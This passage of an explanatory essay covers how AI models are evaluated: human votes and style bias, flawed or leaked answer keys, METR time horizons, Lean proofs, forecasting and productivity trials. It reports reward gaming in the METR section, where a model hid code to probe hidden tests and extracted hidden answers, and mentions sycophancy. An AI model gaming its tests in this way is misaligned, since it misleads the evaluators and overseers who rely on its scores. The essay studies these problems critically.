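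Asking users for feedback later may raise the detection rate, since some will have found out by then that the advice was bad, but it won't help with those who never find out. A dedicated test for sycophancy doesn't depend on users noticing, but it covers only a fault that OpenAI already knows about. The testers' unease was the only signal that might have caught a fault no one had identified, so the promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch is the most useful of these changes, if the company keeps it when the metrics look good.

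### Right answers that look worse

There is less evidence for the opposite failure, in which a better model looks worse. Some comes from a further experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained their models on the ground truth instead of on imitations of human judgement. The models became more accurate, but on the 160 questions that people judged, approval rose only slightly or even fell. The researchers attribute the result on the passage questions to training that rewarded the model for choosing the right answer but not for explaining it. Its explanations were often unconvincing, so judges chose "unsure". The study counted "unsure" as disapproval, so a right answer with a poor explanation became a false rejection.

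A recent case is harder to interpret. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI systems each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people then compared the assistants blind. The assistant trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 solved 67% of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, while NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model and used without its reasoning mode, solved 22%. Yet voters ranked the Muse-trained assistant eighth of the ten. The voting site hid its long reasoning from them, and in 8.6% of its answers the reasoning used up the permitted length, so the site had to ask for a final answer.

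The voters weren't necessarily wrong. Only about 12% of their questions were about mathematics, and an answer that the site has to force a model to give may well be worse for the reader. The researchers conclude that benchmarks and voters measure different things.

### Length and layout

Style is the easiest influence on voters to measure. In Huang and colleagues' first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

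Researchers disagree about which features of style matter most. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an analysis of votes on the site now called Arena, found that length had about eight times the effect of headings, the strongest formatting feature. A cheerful tone also helped a little. In Huang and colleagues' first round, lists and bold text had larger effects than length, but in their second round later that month, length had the largest effect and bold text had none. One likely reason is that long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so their effects are hard to separate.

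The largest of these studies, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. It controls for which models wrote the answers and for other differences between the answers. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52.6%. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 16.8%. Bold text mattered much less when people voted after several exchanges with the models (3.1% higher odds) than after a single one (15.8%). People who keep talking may pay more attention to content, but since users choose whether to continue, the two groups may differ in other ways.

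A site can adjust for style by adding terms for length and formatting to its rating calculation. The adjusted rating predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. When Arena introduced this adjustment in 2024, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Since May 2025, Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default.

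The adjustment can change whether a new model appears to have caught up. In the second round of voting in *RSI Arena*, the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra was level with NVIDIA's after adjustment, at 1,061 points to 1,054, but 93 points behind without it. In extra contests the researchers arranged between the two, voters chose NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and the Astra-trained one 18 times, with the rest undecided.

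It isn't clear that the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and uses no votes. For the 38 models on both lists, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index (1 would mean the same order). Adjusting for formatting gave 0.703, a difference small enough to be chance. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 ranked models by ten places or more and lowered the correlation to 0.635.

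A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it is thorough, and adjusting the ratings for length removes both effects. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that only an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content the same could separate the two effects. Until someone does that at scale, a large gap between a model's original and adjusted ratings is a reason to check its answers against the ground truth, but it doesn't show which rating is right.

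### Training on the votes

Developers can also train the next model on people's votes, which may turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a model trained with a reward model built from English ratings began to write answers far longer than those in the reward model's training data. When asked for a folk-style melody, it added several unrequested sections. With a reward model built from ratings in several languages, answers became slightly shorter, so the effect depends on whose ratings developers use.

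Huang and colleagues tested a whole cycle of this kind. After the first round, they gave each AI system the votes on its own assistant and three more days to train it. In the second round, eight of the ten assistants were closer to NVIDIA's in adjusted rating, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained most, going from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind, as its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. This may well be a real improvement, since a 61-token answer leaves a lot out. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview also gained 98 points, though its answers stayed about the same length.

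The median gain on benchmarks was only two points, on a scale where 100 means matching NVIDIA's assistant. The researchers found no link between gains with voters and gains on benchmarks, but with ten assistants they could have detected only a strong one. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters, while its score rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests. People who came to the site with ordinary questions would have had little chance to notice that change.

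## Tests with an answer key, and what happens when experts get the key wrong

Length, tone and bold text don't affect the score when a program checks a model's output against an answer key. The score still depends on the judgement of the people who wrote the questions and the key.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is a simple example. Expert mathematicians write and vet original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and it gets one point or none. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level.

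For programming, the key is a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real repairs to open-source software. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes its own fix. Some hidden tests check whether the fix works, and others check whether it broke anything else. The fix must pass them all. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 such tasks, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

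The program that compares answers can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. A model answered P/(3√6), and the key had (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

### Saturation

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on FrontierMath Tier 4, as Epoch AI reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a corrected version, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98%. Two of the 43 problems are public and Epoch AI scores models on the other 41, so 98% means 40 correct answers, and a successor can improve on that by only one. Even a perfect score wouldn't reliably show that a successor can solve every such problem, because a model that solves 98% of them would get all 41 right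 about 44% of the time.

This is saturation, and it can happen well below 100%. The answer key for the Arabic test ArabicMMLU has so many errors that its developers put the highest practical score at about 96%. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI asked whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

Models can also saturate a test without mastering the subject. Ansari and colleagues found that the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered nearly 90% of well-posed questions correctly on most of their physics tests. They then gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

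### What the audits found

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review assisted by an unnamed AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The version it released on 12 June corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. That is more than the AI had flagged by May, and Epoch AI doesn't explain who found the rest. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. After the correction, every model's score rose and the rankings stayed similar.

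*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

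OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are flawed. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. A ceiling like this would produce the kind of slowdown that OpenAI had noticed.

OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.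 The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents and researcher to cite tests that were too lax, which let incomplete fixes pass.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most 70%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and passing a broken task is weak evidence that the fix was right.

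In the physics study, faculty and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, audited six benchmarks. They attributed 19 of 308 apparent errors to the model, 194 to the questions or answer keys, and 95 to the grading. On the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, they threw out 86 of 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

These corrections changed how the models compared. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had led GPT-5.6 Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%, but after the audit they were level at about 90%. On CritPt, Sol's lead over Gemini grew from about 15 percentage points to 33. The audit may have favoured Sol on four of the six tests, because on those the physicists reviewed only questions that Sol had failed. Faulty questions that only the other models had failed stayed in.

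A key's mistakes make up a larger share of a model's failures as the model gets stronger, which helps explain how faulty questions and keys could cause 63% of the apparent errors. Suppose that 100 answers in a key of 1,000 are wrong, and that a model never matches a wrong one. A model that can solve half of the questions loses 100 points to the key and 450 to its own mistakes, so the key accounts for 18% of its failures. For a model that can solve 95%, the key accounts for 100 of 145 failures, or 69%. For a model that can solve 99%, it accounts for 92%.

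### How a worse model can score higher

A wrong key lowers every model's score, but it needn't lower them all equally. Let k be the share of keys that are wrong, p the share of questions a model can really solve, and m the share of wrong keys that it reproduces. Its score S is then

S = (1 − k)·p + k·m

If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that can solve 95% of the questions and has never seen the key scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. A model that can solve only 90% would score 81%, but if it learned half of the wrong answers during training, it gains 5 points, scores 86% and appears to be the better model.

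The weaker model overtakes the stronger one once it has learned more than 45% of the wrong keys. If fewer than about 4.8% of the keys were wrong, the weaker model would still score lower even if it learned every wrong one. An error rate of 2% therefore could not change the ranking in this comparison, but the audits found rates far above 4.8%.

### Leaked answers

Models can learn an answer key because developers often train them on public text that contains the answers. SWE-bench is especially exposed because the original repairs are public. In its February audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns to try to draw out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the human repair or the task's wording for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini gave the new code and the line numbers where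 it belonged.

Faulty tests can reveal that answers have leaked into a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not spell out. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A solver working only from the description would probably have failed, so passing a faulty task can be a sign of a leak, though a model may also have guessed what the test's author had in mind.

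Keeping the questions private helps, but some people still have access to them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, before the June correction, had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest to check whether this access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4 it did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, solving 55% of them against 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the check could miss a modest advantage. With only 53 held-back solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, a gap there would need to be about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

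The same model also solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that saved it much of the work. Epoch AI has since built a test from unsolved mathematical problems, so there was no solution to leak.

### Tasks too long to write or time

Writing a key gets harder as the task gets longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of task they can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is the average time of their successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times, and automatic checks decide whether each attempt succeeded. METR fits an S-shaped curve to predict the model's chance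 of success at each task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes faster. Its chance of success varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

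Long tasks take a lot of work to make. Each needs a clear result that a program can score, and METR has to time people completing it. Timing a 40-hour task with three specialists would take 120 hours of skilled work, even if all three succeeded. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, so the estimated horizon depends on a few tasks.

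In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software for running models. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

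| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures gives too low a figure if the model could have done some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range becomes so wide. METR had measured horizons doubling about every four months, so the gap between the lowest and highest estimates is about a year and a half of progress at that pace.

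METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still had to judge whether Sol had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. It concluded that Sol had not, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

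People also decide what counts as cheating. At METR, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check them. If nobody notices the cheating, the run counts as a success.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's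 Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand, so they are less certain than METR's own earlier ones.

The writer Ramez Naam argues that such tests overstate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says that tests a program can mark favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. He also cites OpenAI's data on its staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR accepts part of this. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. A horizon can still be a fair way to compare a successor with its predecessor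 on clear-cut tasks, but a longer horizon doesn't show that the successor is equally far ahead in ordinary work.

### Who corrects the key

AI now finds mistakes in answer keys that the experts who wrote and vetted them had missed. People then have to decide whether to accept the correction, which is easy if the AI can point to something small. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm that the two expressions for the rope's tension are equal. Another of the physics problems didn't specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four, and a physicist can see this once someone mentions it. Deciding is much harder when the AI offers a long derivation of a different answer to a research-level problem.

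So far, people have made the final decisions in the large audits, and they have done more than approve the AI's findings. On SWE-bench Pro, engineers found 49 more broken tasks than the AI route did, though both started from the same list, which an automated filter had picked. The physicists auditing CritPt didn't have the official answers, so they derived their own.

Auditors who review only the questions one model was marked wrong on never see the wrong keys that model has learned. In the worked example, suppose they review every question the weaker model was marked wrong on and correct any wrong keys. Half of the wrong keys remain, because the weaker model's answers matched them. Both scores rise, to 90.25% for the better model and 90.5% for the weaker one, so the weaker model is still ahead.

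*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a new Arabic language model, describes a better rule. The model's developers collected every question on which at least one of several strong models disagreed with the key, and three AI models then reviewed each one. In the worked example, this rule would send all the wrong keys to the auditors, because the better model disagrees with them. For about half of the questions that the developers removed, at least two of the three reviewers blamed a wrong key. The developers acknowledge that their method can't find faults in questions that all the models "pass". It would miss a wrong key if all the models had learned the key's wrong answer or made the same mistake as its author.

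Auditors may also lack the experts to check every question. The physicists reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they had no experts in the remaining subfields. Developers can keep the old answers to such questions, which risks penalising the better model, or accept the AI's answers, which lets an AI decide what counts as correct. Dropping the questions avoids both problems, but it may remove the hardest part of the test, where a successor is most likely to differ from its predecessor.

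## Judging by results instead of by reading

Only someone who can solve the problems can write an answer key, but anyone who knows the rules of chess can record the result of a match. Today's chess programs, called engines, play so far above human level that nobody can fully explain why one engine's moves are better than another's, but anyone can make two engines play each other and count the wins. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as its main example for this reason.

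### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, set out this idea in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. Believing that Kasparov is stronger therefore doesn't help him predict any particular move, but it does help him predict who will win.

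A player shows skill by consistently coming out ahead against an opponent who is trying to prevent it. Unpredictable moves aren't evidence of skill, even when the overall result is predictable, because the same is true of a fair coin. Nobody can reliably guess each toss, but about half will be heads.

A person who records the results of chess games records every loss correctly and never records a false one. In the terms used earlier for human judges, the detection rate is 100% and the false rejection rate is zero, and neither changes as the engines get stronger. A worse successor therefore can't be judged better because its mistakes are harder to see.

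Judging by results works only when people agree beforehand on what counts as winning. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two AI pioneers that no computer would beat him by 1978. They disagreed about what computers would achieve, but a match could settle the bet. Levy won the match 4.5 to 1.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

Judging by results also takes many games. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, which is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. If two equal players drew half their games, about three out of four six-game matches between them would still have a winner. If Deep Blue's true expected score was 58%, as in that match, then by the formula for counting votes it would take up to about 380 games to confirm its lead (fewer if many are draws), which two engines can easily play.

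Finally, the loser must not be able to make a loss look like a win. The rules of chess prevent this, but a programming test environment may not, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics now comes closest to chess. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs, and a program checks that every step is valid. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs. The accompanying document is 249 pages long, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only the theorem statements and the definitions they use, not the arguments in the document.

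Without such a check, people have to read the proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried ten unpublished research problems that a group of mathematicians had set as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that the company first claimed six solutions, then withdrew one.

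OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained both kinds of proof. A model that OpenAI has not released to the public wrote the 722 manuscripts, which are grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Less than a day later, it withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. It says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

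About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the proofs not yet verified in Lean. Experts still have to check these by reading them, and there are hundreds.

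A developer could compare a successor with its predecessor by giving both the same list of formal statements and counting the proofs that Lean accepts, without anyone having to understand the proofs. The developer would have to count failures as well as successes and give both models the same computing power. OpenAI's published results don't yet allow such a comparison. Willison (2026) noticed that when OpenAI announced the ten results in August, it didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. For the October release it did give a total of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 372 families amount to about 9% of that, but a family and a problem may not be the same unit. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

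Lean checks the statement as written in the file, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if the author declares both as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because no natural number is negative. A theorem that relies on such a subtraction may be true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. Lean will also accept a proof of any conclusion if the author's assumptions contradict each other.

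In September 2026 OpenAI announced its best-known result, a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and supplied a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then showed that the Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but Lean has not checked the paper's argument.

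People therefore still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. This is much less work than checking a long proof, but it takes someone who understands the theorem. For Lean's public AI leaderboard, people carefully review every new problem before it joins the benchmark, and solutions are checked automatically.

A correct proof may also be of little interest. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that Lean does not establish that a theorem is new or that it matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his specialty and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. If two models prove the same number of theorems, the count can't show which chose better problems.

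### Forecasts that events settle

Someone who can't assess an argument about who will win next year's election can wait for the result. People commonly compare forecasters using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

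The score rewards honest forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, and one who gives 60% will score a worse 0.22. A forecast of 70% gets the best average score, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

The gap between the two is small, and the worse forecaster scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. A judge would need about 880 such questions to detect the difference as reliably as in the earlier calculations for votes. The questions would also have to be independent, because forecasts about 880 companies could all go wrong together in one recession.

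The main drawback of judging by results is the wait. Fluri and colleagues noted in 2023 that they couldn't measure how accurate the newest models' forecasts were until the events had taken place, and some of their questions ran to 2050. A developer who wants to compare two models before a release has to use questions that settle within weeks, and the model that does better on these may not be better at predicting the next decade. Questions that have already settled are also unreliable, because the outcomes may be in a model's training data. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues left out questions that would settle before 2025.

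A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If a widely trusted model predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The model then scores well without knowing anything about the bank. This matters little when two models are compared in a test, but more when people act on a model's predictions.

### Looking for contradictions

Fluri and colleagues proposed a way to find some mistakes without waiting for a result. Their method uses rules about how the true answers to related questions must themselves be related. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. When a model breaks such a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

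Researchers tested whether Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person, rates positions consistently. Its ratings run from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after that move. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the rating. Leela's ratings nearly always followed these rules. Among 200,000 pawnless positions, however, about 0.6% had ratings that changed by more than 0.25 when the board was rotated or mirrored. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to 0% once that move was played.

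An engine can therefore win its matches and still make occasional mistakes that an amateur can recognise. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so making the engine stronger also made it more consistent. But when engines had different designs, the stronger one wasn't necessarily more consistent.

Language models were far less consistent. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date, for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, which should add up to 100%. The sum was off by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of the pairs for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4. A harder check compared the probabilities of two events with the probability of each given the other. On that check, the share of large violations fell only from 68.6% for GPT-3.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.

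A developer could be tempted to train or prompt a model to pass such checks. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its rate of large violations on those pairs fell to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded questions and its conditional probabilities became no more consistent. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass all of these checks and be useless. So although a contradiction proves that a model has made a mistake, a successor with fewer contradictions may not be more accurate.

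These checks are most useful when the outcome will never be known. If a court jails a suspect before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have offended again if released. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to a suspect but approved it for an otherwise identical one with a worse record. Such contradictions reveal a problem even when nobody knows the right decision. Other researchers have cross-examined models over several turns to find subtler contradictions, although on questions with known answers.

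### Timing the work

Developers sell new models partly on the claim that they help people work faster, which researchers can test by timing people's work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were programmers with an average of five years' experience on their large public software projects. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

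Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. On average, 34 economists had forecast that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts had forecast a 38% cut.

The programmers misjudged AI's effect but were otherwise reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, checking the output, waiting and doing nothing on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, but the researchers found no clear evidence that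 the lower effort explained the slowdown.

The programmers reported their own working times, so the measurement wasn't wholly independent of them. But if their beliefs had biased their reports, AI would have looked faster than it was. The researchers also found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown. They warned against assuming that AI slows programmers down in other settings, or that later models would do so in the same setting.

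METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In this trial, 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% range: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put people off too. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is likely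 larger, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

A trial that compares a successor with its predecessor could avoid much of this problem, since nobody would have to work without AI. It would still need to be large. The range for the new recruits in METR's second trial is 24 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to a quarter of that width would take about 16 times as many tasks. A successor that saves programmers 5% of their time compared with its predecessor would be valuable, but a trial of METR's size would probably not detect the saving.

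### More code, few more releases

Companies can avoid the cost of a trial by counting what their programmers produce. Becker and colleagues distrusted such counts, because AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and programmers can split one change into several. So they had each programmer define the tasks before a random draw decided which ones allowed AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gains from AI coding tools at each stage from first draft to finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with another who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before AI tools were as common. Programmers who used all three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that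 work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces grew moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them.

The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code and manage its release, so faster writing leaves more work waiting for them. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, and the researchers estimate it at 0.25 between the output of AI and human effort. To see what this means, suppose that finished output depends equally on code C and human review R, with both starting at 1:

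output = (½·C⁻³ + ½·R⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If C doubles and R stays the same, output rises by 21%. If C becomes unlimited, output rises by only 26%.

The study was not randomised, and programmers may adopt a tool just when they are about to become busier. The researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption, and they ran similar tests on tools without AI as a check. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use.

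Some evidence suggests that reviewing code is getting harder. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers. By May 2026 their individual output had risen, but time spent reviewing changes, bugs per programmer and incidents per change had risen several times faster.

Either kind of count can mislead a developer comparing two models. A newer model that writes more code may only give people more to review. One that writes much better code may hardly change the number of releases if reviewers are already working as fast as they can. Results close to the model's output are easy to attribute to the model but may not matter, while results that do matter also depend on many other people.

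### Where no result arrives in time

Advice often has no measurable result. A person who follows a model's advice to leave a job never sees what would have happened otherwise, and a company that adopts a model's strategy can't rerun the year with another model's. A research direction can take years to pay off, and sensible ones often fail. Honesty is even harder to judge by results, because a successful lie leaves everyone believing that the model told the truth.

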